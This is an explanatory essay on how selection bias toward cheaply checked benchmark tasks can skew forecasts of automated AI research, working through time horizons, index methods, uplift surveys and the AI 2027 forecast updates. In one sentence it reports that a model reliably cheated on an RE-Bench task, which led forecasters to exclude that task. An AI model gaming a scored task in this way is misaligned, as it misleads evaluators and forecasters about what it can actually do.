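# Selection bias in the evidence for forecasts of automated AI research

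## What the forecasts predict and what they rest on

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of their next models. *Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems, partly or wholly without people. Forecasters try to predict when it will happen, mainly because it might lead to *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

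Much of the public evidence for these dates comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a model has to speed up a Python tool for testing stock trades by a factor of about thirty without breaking it. A skilled person needs about eight hours, and a program can check the result by running the code. But somebody at an AI company also has to decide whether the tool was worth speeding up, which of ten half-formed ideas should get the month's computing budget, and whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea or a bug. Judging those decisions takes an expert's time and sometimes months of waiting. If the tests mostly cover work like the trading tool, it is unclear how much they can show about automating research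 as a whole.

The research group Epoch AI uses the word "streetlighting" for the danger of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. To map the work that is harder to measure, its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). The raters acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a similar picture of its own work. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that "large performance gaps persist" when it has to choose goals.

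### Selection bias and bad tests

*Selection bias* is error that arises because what someone observes differs systematically from what they want to know about. *Publication bias* is one form of it, in which people publish or withhold results depending on what the results show. An *optimistic* forecast predicts earlier or faster automation, whether or not that is desirable. The worry is that selection bias makes forecasts too optimistic.

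This is a different problem from a test measuring its own target badly. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks with objective scoring functions, has two examples of the latter. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used RE-Bench but excluded two tasks, one because a model could do well by luck if it had enough attempts, and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. In both cases the score was a poor guide to performance on the task itself, and a better-designed task would fix that.

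The fix does not remove selection bias. The five remaining tasks may measure exactly what their designers intended, but they are still tasks for which somebody could write a scoring function. If models are better at such tasks than at the rest of research, or improve faster at them, a forecast based on the scores can be wrong even if every score is correct. Addressing this problem requires evidence about the rest of research, which more careful grading does not provide.

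### How to compute a time horizon

Many forecasts start from a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation METR, introduced this measure using 170 tasks, from single steps of about a second to software projects of up to 30 hours. All the tasks are scored automatically.

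The researchers first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, which on the longer tasks were only 286 of 558. For 21 tasks that no one had attempted, they estimated the length themselves. Each model then tried each task about eight times. If a task was scored on a sliding scale, the researchers used a threshold set at human performance to decide whether the model had succeeded.

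The next step is to fit a curve for each model:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve to the data gives *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If β were 1 (with natural logarithms), o3 would have a two-thirds chance of completing a 55-minute task and a one-third chance of completing a 220-minute task. Its chance would reach 80% only at about 27 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues observed a similar gap, with horizons at 80% success four to six times shorter than at 50%.

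Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. Its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240) for 2019 to 2025. More recently, Anthropic has put the doubling time at roughly four months.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together. The slope still depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues filtered for automatic checking, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the main task set. Horizons also depend on which people are timed. On a handful of METR's coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times, so a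 "two-hour task" is one that takes a competent newcomer two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

### How an index joins many benchmarks

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%, often within a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their equation resembles the one for time horizons:

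$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and the slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Stretching or shifting the scale would not change the fit, so the researchers fix it by assigning one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

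An old model and a new one that share no test can still be compared if a middling model took both the old one's easy test and the new one's hard test. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so the statistical model infers about four fifths of them.

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Capability on this scale also correlated well with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), and the yearly rise corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four to five months. The index itself uses a more readable scale, on which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the frontier at 161 points in August 2026, rising by 15 a year.

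Stitching benchmarks together solves the problem of saturation, but skills that no benchmark covers still carry no weight in *C*. A single number also can't fully describe the skills that benchmarks do cover. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that involves images. The close match between *C* and time horizons is good evidence that the two measures pick up something in common, but weak evidence about work that neither includes.

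### Evidence other than benchmarks

Controlled experiments measure *uplift*, the ratio of people's working speed with AI to their speed without it, so 2x means twice as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Such studies are also getting harder to run because many developers now have several AI agents working at once (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), which makes any measure based on time per task less reliable.

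Surveying staff is much cheaper and can cover parts of the job that no benchmark measures, but the answers are opinions. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Forecasters also use figures that companies release about themselves, such as revenue or the share of research tasks that AI handles. Outside assessments with privileged access are the rarest source. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

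Benchmarks have started to cover research judgement too. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended research problems and had each model design experiments that a fixed coding agent carried out. The benchmark measures how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert. By that measure, frontier models have doubled their efficiency every 3.0 months since December 2025. By final score, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent speed-up, so a forecaster could take two very different slopes from the same benchmark. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the benchmark fixes the problems in advance and covers only the part of taste that leads to a final score.

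### From a trend to a date: the forecast behind *AI 2027*

Forecasts of automated AI research predict different milestones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts when an AI system will train a more powerful successor with no human involved. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) relies mainly on public information. Clark puts the odds at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, which METR published in February 2026, predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032.

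The best-documented series of forecasts began in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In the scenario's supporting forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and can run in 30 times as many copies as the company has research engineers.

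One of their two methods extended the time-horizon trend. It started from 15 minutes, the length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time, and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks, because the measurements could not establish it. Lifland's central guess was ten years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. The measurements also could not establish whether the doubling time would stay constant. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or roughly six years at a steady pace. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, it takes about three years. Lifland gave these two scenarios equal odds. After further adjustments, including one for AI speeding up its own development, both forecasters had a median of 2027.

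Their other method tried to correct for what benchmarks leave out. They fitted a curve to the best RE-Bench scores, which pointed to models reaching the level of the best people some time in 2026. They then added months for the remaining gaps between RE-Bench and the real job, such as handling huge codebases and running several projects at once. Lifland added 6 months for working without ready-made tests and from only a vague description of the goal, Jurkovic added 3, and two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch added 18. The central guesses for all the gaps add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, at the 2024 pace of progress. Their medians were 2027, 2028 and 2032, respectively. These forecasters tried to quantify the effect of selection, but their totals differed by a factor of more than two because there was little to measure for most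 of the gaps.

Within weeks, Lifland moved both medians two years later. AI Futures Project's replacement model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up progress less along the way.

### What went into the 2026 updates

The new model simulates how AI, human labour and computing power combine to produce progress. The first milestone it forecasts is an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used time horizons to set that point, and the forecast dates were sensitive to them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included a new version of METR's task set, results for newer models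 and a cut in the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

By August the forecasters wanted an alternative to time horizons, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added revenue and coding uplift as measures, and favoured coding uplift. The simple version of the uplift forecast needs three numbers: uplift today (*U*₀), uplift at the milestone being forecast (*U*\*), and the time *d* in which uplift minus 1 doubles.

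$$\text{time remaining}=d\cdot\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

With Kokotajlo's values of 2x, 20x and 5 months, the formula gives about 21 months, or May 2028. No program graded these inputs. The 2x is a compromise between METR's experiment, a private estimate of 1.7x, and an Anthropic survey in which staff put their uplift at 4x. The 5-month doubling time draws on surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. According to a footnote, however, the 1.25x is a median among thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey. After a correction for an unusually strong model, the surveys alone imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which moves the formula's date to November 2027.

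Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found it somewhat encouraging that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat less encouraging than it looks, because the same three people chose the parameters for each method and all three methods feed the same underlying model.

In November the dates moved again, by a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human research team in the world working without AI. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They used six methods:

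| Method | Input and calculation | Date | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace of AI progress, continued in a straight line until models have the judgement of a top research team | July or September 2027 | Automatic scores, plus the forecasters' estimates of how judgement grows |
| Labour uplift | Reported uplift, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
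| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, with the trend continued | Late 2027 | Company figures |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extra uplift that each ECI point brings, assumed to keep growing in a straight line | December 2027, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago | Automatic scores, combined with self-reports for the December date |
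| Tom Davidson's toy model | About a year to superintelligence, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 | A theoretical assumption |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 | Outside assessment |

The 1.7x is the forecasters' interpretation of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they name as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (its main measurement was 1.9x) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to the historical pace of 1 also gives about 1.7x.

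This input is an outside assessment, but the 1.9x comes from an internal index. It is the growth rate of that index, which pools many test scores, and most of the tests have clear goals and checkable results, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A public curve supports the 1.9x, but there is much less public evidence for the 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that it is unclear how well findings from tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work. METR had far better access than any outsider reading public benchmarks, but its evidence on the pace of progress still came mostly from tasks with clear answers.

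The filtering step depends heavily on that number. In August, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model. Filtering keeps those unlikely futures and discards the rest, so if 1.7x is too high, it keeps the wrong ones. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, which moved the predicted arrival later.

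In the table, the method that rests only on self-reports gives the latest date, and the one that rests on METR's assessment gives the earliest. This order is consistent with automatic scores running ahead of real research, but it is poor evidence for it. The filtered model lets automation speed up further progress, which the simple extrapolations ignore, and that alone would bring its date forward. The forecasters also think that an exponential may underestimate labour uplift, while the self-reports may overstate it.

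The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same evidence more cautiously. He thinks the updates go in the right direction but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he also wonders why people needed a METR report to change their forecasts, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace.

### A sceptic's reading

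Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) disputes that this will lead to an explosion. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

In a simplified model, each improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement *g* times as large. If *g* is 1 or more, the process sustains itself. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, *g* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the follow-on improvements add only 11% to 25% to the original one. Naam's reasons for expecting a weak loop include that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam also argues that real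 AI research is harder than either benchmarks or forecasts suggest.

Naam disagrees with the AI Futures Project partly about dates, but also questions whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 without refuting the argument. Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and six weeks later METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. The estimate counts somewhat against this part of Naam's case, because a doubling is an acceleration, though far from a runaway one. Naam accepts that the argument could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and asks for better data. For now, Naam uses much the same data as the optimists, and part of the essay converts ECI scores into METR time horizons.

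## How the cost of measurement can bias a forecast

Suppose someone could list every task in AI research at a leading company and draw one at random, weighted by the hours people spend on each. Let *y* be AI performance on that task, for example a model's chance of completing it. Let *S* be 1 if anyone has measured performance on tasks like it, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster wants E[*y*], the average over the whole list. Benchmarks provide E[*y* | *S* = 1], the average over the measured part.

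Whether *S* is 1 depends largely on *verification cost*, the money, time and expert attention it takes to decide whether a piece of work is good. A *cheaply checked task*, whose result a program can grade quickly and repeatedly, is much more likely to end up in a benchmark. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the researchers wanted a broad and representative battery of about 20,000 test items, but later removed some datasets because they could not score the answers automatically. Even a company with full access to its own research has this problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeed at real tasks from its researchers, but only where the company could establish the outcome.

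### The covariance formula

The definition of covariance gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y,S)=E[yS]-E[y]\,P(S=1)$$

The product *yS* is zero for every unmeasured task and equals *y* for every measured one, so E[*yS*] is P(*S* = 1) · E[*y* | *S* = 1]. Substituting this and dividing by P(*S* = 1) gives the bias:

$$E[y\mid S=1]-E[y]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,S)}{P(S=1)}$$

The covariance is positive if AI does better on measured tasks than on the rest, negative if it does worse, and zero if it does equally well on both. If it is zero, even a benchmark made up entirely of coding problems would give the right average for all of research. Measuring mostly tasks that are easy to check therefore biases the average only if AI does better or worse on those tasks than on others.

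Suppose that 40% of the work is easy to check, and AI succeeds at 80% of it but at only 30% of the rest, which nobody measures. The measured average is 80%, but the true average is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, so the benchmark is 30 points too high. This gap equals the covariance between being measured and success, 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12, divided by the share of work that is measured, 0.4.

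The covariance need not be positive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex inference coding, which is writing the code that runs finished models. A program can test much of that code, so at least one of the agents' weaknesses is in work that should be fairly easy to check.

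*Big data, big problems* (2021) sets out an equivalent formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

$$\text{bias}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_y$$

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the spread of that quantity. Statisticians applied the formula to surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. Official records gave the true uptake, so they could calculate ρ from each survey's error. Nobody has a true figure for AI research, so ρ can't be calculated this way there, and collecting more of the same data does not remove the bias. In the example, adding a thousand tasks that are cheap to check would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 80%.

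Reweighting the measured tasks to match the real mix of work might not help much either. Suppose half the work in the example is engineering, of which 60% is cheap to check, and half is planning, of which 20% is. AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that are cheap to check and 30% of the rest, so it succeeds at 60% of all engineering and 40% of all planning. Engineering is half the work but three quarters of the measured tasks. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a paper about ranking systems, separates the error caused by such a lopsided mix from the error caused by selection within each category. By its method, 5 points of the 30-point gap between the measured success rate of 80% and the true rate of 50% come from the mix, and 25 come from selection within engineering and within planning. A forecaster who gave the two halves equal weight would not remove even the 5 points, because the measured success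 rate is 80% in both.

### Level gaps and slope gaps

A forecast also needs a rate of improvement. Performance on measured tasks can differ from performance on the real work by a fixed amount (a *level gap*) or in how fast it improves (a *slope gap*). The effect of each gap on a predicted date is easiest to see with time horizons, where the time remaining is the number of doublings still needed times the doubling time.

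If the time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every 4 months, it will reach a milestone of 167 hours, about one working month, after 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. These numbers are illustrative, although METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does call measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose the horizon on real research is a third as long, a little over 5 hours, but doubles just as fast. Making up the factor of three takes another 1.6 doublings, which adds 6.3 months. If the horizon also doubles more slowly, every 6 months, the total rises to 29.8 months.

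| Assumption about real research | Months to a working month (167 hours) | Months to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 13.5 | 27.9 |
| Horizon three times shorter | 19.9 | 34.2 |
| Three times shorter, and doubling every 6 months | 29.8 | 51.3 |

The level gap adds 6.3 months for any milestone. The slope gap adds about 10 months for the nearer milestone and 17 for the farther one, because the ratio between the two horizons doubles every year at these doubling times. By the time AI could do a month of real research, its benchmark horizon would be about 2,800 hours, and a forecaster who relied on the benchmark would have expected the milestone 16 months earlier.

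Like Kwa and colleagues, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts more weight on the slope than on the current level, arguing that it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At a 4-month doubling time, that difference amounts to less than two months of progress, but the argument holds only if the slope is the same on real work as on the benchmark.

METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, at different absolute levels, which is some evidence that domains may differ in level but not in slope. This is mildly reassuring, although it covers only domains with tasks that can be scored, since nobody can compute a horizon without them. Level gaps can also be much larger than a factor of three. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold gap would add 27 months at the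 same doubling time.

A gap in growth rate can delay a forecast much more than a gap in level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) tentatively extrapolates that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, based on a horizon that has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. That date is about 21 months, or seven doublings, after the paper's publication in September 2026. If horizons on real projects were a third as long but grew at the same rate, the date would move back by less than five months. If they started at the same level but doubled every 6 months, the seven doublings would take until early 2030.

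A single comparison of benchmark scores with expert judgements of the same models' real work can reveal a level gap, but finding a slope gap requires at least one more comparison, with later models.

### A published case where the sign is unknown

Selection can distort a slope even when nobody has picked which tasks to test. *Algorithmic progress* means that better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated its rate using data on existing language models, including their size, amount of training text, date and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They treated all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time.

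Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, asks what happens if some developers have better algorithms than others. In a simplified version that looks only at the amount of training data, the loss *L* follows

$$\ln L=\ln B-\beta\ln D-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)-\beta\varepsilon$$

*D* is the amount of data, *Y* is the year, and ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind that year's trend. *B* and *Y*₀ are constants. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year divided by β. The dataset does not contain ε, so the estimate omits it. This does not bias the estimate as long as ε is unrelated to *D*.

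But developers choose how much data to use, and they probably know how good their algorithms are when they choose. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the estimate attributes gains from algorithms to data, which makes β too large and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. The estimate of progress could also be too high, because a developer that is ahead on algorithms can release a leading model without collecting as much data as its rivals. Whitfill proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that the bias in estimated progress always has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and ln *D*.

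In simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors too seriously, because they depend on an assumption about how much algorithms vary between developers.

One comparison suggests which sign is right. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β at around 0.37, while the 2024 paper estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference implies that the paper overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. The original paper attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the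 criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks the computing power needed to train a model of given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, partly because several different methods also point to fast progress.

An error of that size could change the conclusion of some forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, using existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share is 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

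### Why unmeasured work can matter more than its share

Averaging over tasks implies that strong performance on one can make up for weak performance on another. A research project usually needs all its parts, though. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. If the parts follow one another, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

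This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. A 100-day project would take 28 days, because 80 days of work shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. Even infinitely fast AI could not get it below 20 days. Speeding up a smaller part helps much less. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about designing computer hardware, calculates that speeding up one fifth of the work twentyfold makes the whole only 1.235 times faster.

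Suppose that benchmarks cover only the 80%. If AI goes from ten times to a hundred times faster at that part, the benchmarks show a tenfold improvement, but the project's overall speed-up rises only from 3.6 to 4.8. If AI instead stays at ten times and doubles the speed of the remaining 20%, the overall speed-up rises to 5.6 while the benchmark results stay the same.

The unmeasured fifth also takes up 20 of the 28 days, or 71%. A random draw weighted by hours would now mostly pick unmeasured tasks. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives managing ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model as two examples of bottlenecks that benchmark evidence does not account for.

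Bottlenecks can also make a trend accelerate temporarily. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some of the algorithms that training depends on but not others. If two necessary processes each account for half the computing cost, making one of them ten times cheaper makes the whole 1.8 times cheaper. Making that same process ten times cheaper again raises the overall factor only to 1.98. Progress therefore speeds up and then stalls, unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where verification is cheap, such as in making finished models run efficiently, than where it is expensive, such as in designing new architectures. A forecaster who fitted a curve in the middle of a growth spurt would extrapolate an acceleration that was about to end.

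### If research changes to suit AI

This arithmetic assumes that people will keep doing research the same way. They may not, which is a serious objection to the bottleneck argument. If AI can set up and run experiments cheaply, a company with ten ideas can try a small version of each and keep whichever scores best, instead of picking one in advance. That replaces much of a hard judgement with ten tasks that are cheap to check.

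Suppose such changes raise the easily checked share of the work in the earlier example from 40% to 70%. The true average success rate then rises from 50% to 65%, although AI has not become better at any single task. The benchmark's bias halves to 15 points because the work is now more like the tasks in the benchmark.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this to Gustafson's law, the standard reply to Amdahl's: instead of doing a fixed amount of work faster, use the extra capacity to do more of the work that speeds up well. Tadepalli's model allows for something similar. People move to the tasks AI cannot do, and plentiful output from the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce output from the others. If AI can do a share α of tasks and its labour is unlimited, research output can grow by at most a factor of

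$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one kind of task can stand in for another. With α at 80% and no substitution at all (σ = 0), the ceiling is 5, the same as under Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, it is about 62. So an unmeasured fifth of the work could be a severe constraint or a fairly loose one, depending on a parameter that is hard to pin down. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings of one study that Tadepalli draws on, about how well computing power can replace research labour, inconclusive.

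Trying every idea takes computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, though they think better extrapolation from small experiments is plausible. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company that tests ten ideas at small scale may still need somebody's judgement to decide which one to scale up, and then months to find out whether that decision was right.

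## Which evaluations get built

A kind of research task appears in the evidence only if somebody has built a test for it. The builders have to write tasks, measure how long people take on them, run the models and grade the results, then repeat much of this for every new model. A grading program takes effort to write but can then grade each attempt with almost no further effort, whereas an expert has to grade every attempt from scratch.

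### What a test costs

The easiest way to create a benchmark task is to reuse one that already has a scoring rule. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, consists of 75 contests from the website Kaggle, for which the organisers had already supplied data and a metric. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that 38% reused existing benchmarks or exams. AI can also speed up task writing, a possibility that benchmark builders discuss in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* But *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) found that many automatically generated benchmarks capture only simplified fragments of real jobs.

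Timing how long people take to complete tasks is expensive. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR paid the professionals who attempted its tasks $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. At that rate, the 2,529 hours behind its first time horizons would cost about $125,000 to $250,000 before bonuses. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks with three successful attempts each would cost at least $1.2 million, or $2.4 million if half the attempts failed, as about half did on METR's longer tasks. That is a large expense for a non-profit like METR, though a very small one for the companies whose models it tests. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs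 to spend several weeks on a task.

Running the models also costs money. *EarlyEval* (2026) takes costs for two versions of SWE-bench from a public leaderboard, while *ResearchGym* (2026) and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimate their own. *ResearchGym* asks agents to develop new methods for the problems in five recent papers, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* is a set of long command-line tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a very different test, called a shadow evaluation, in which an agent gets six days to answer the research question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors review the result.

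| Test | Cost of running it once |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues, with unit tests that check each fix) | Several hundred dollars |
| *ResearchGym* | Over $300 in model fees, plus about $360 for a GPU |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software issues that involve images) | Over $2,200 for the costliest of three models |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* | $285 to $30,581, depending on the model |
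| Shadow evaluation of one research question | Up to $3,000 in model fees, plus GPU time and days of expert review |

On the terminal benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model and cost about a hundred times as much to test as the cheapest one. Testing it cost an average of $101 per task it solved and $664 per task it did not. For every model, at least 83% of the money was spent on tasks it never solved. A test needs some unsolved tasks to avoid saturation, so an informative test of long tasks is likely to be expensive.

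Evaluators can save money by testing cheaper models, but forecasters most need results for the strongest models performing at their best. On the long AI research and development tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7 (0.772 against 0.790) for $16.50 a task instead of $89.90. Small choices in the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, can also multiply the bill by ten, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

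In the shadow evaluations, neither agent used half of its $3,000 budget, so the fees for each question were lower than for one pass of SWE-bench Multimodal with the most expensive model. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days and required an expert on that exact question.

Kwa and colleagues measured how long people took to grade models' fixes to issues in METR's own code, a much smaller kind of work than a research project. METR's engineers took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt and agreed closely with each other (correlations of 88% to 91%). Outside contractors, who were less specialised, took 8 minutes and agreed much less (50% to 60%). At 3.5 minutes per attempt, an engineer would need about 79 hours to grade one model's roughly 1,360 attempts at METR's main task set. Half of the issues had taken an engineer only five minutes to fix, and a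 research project would take far longer to review.

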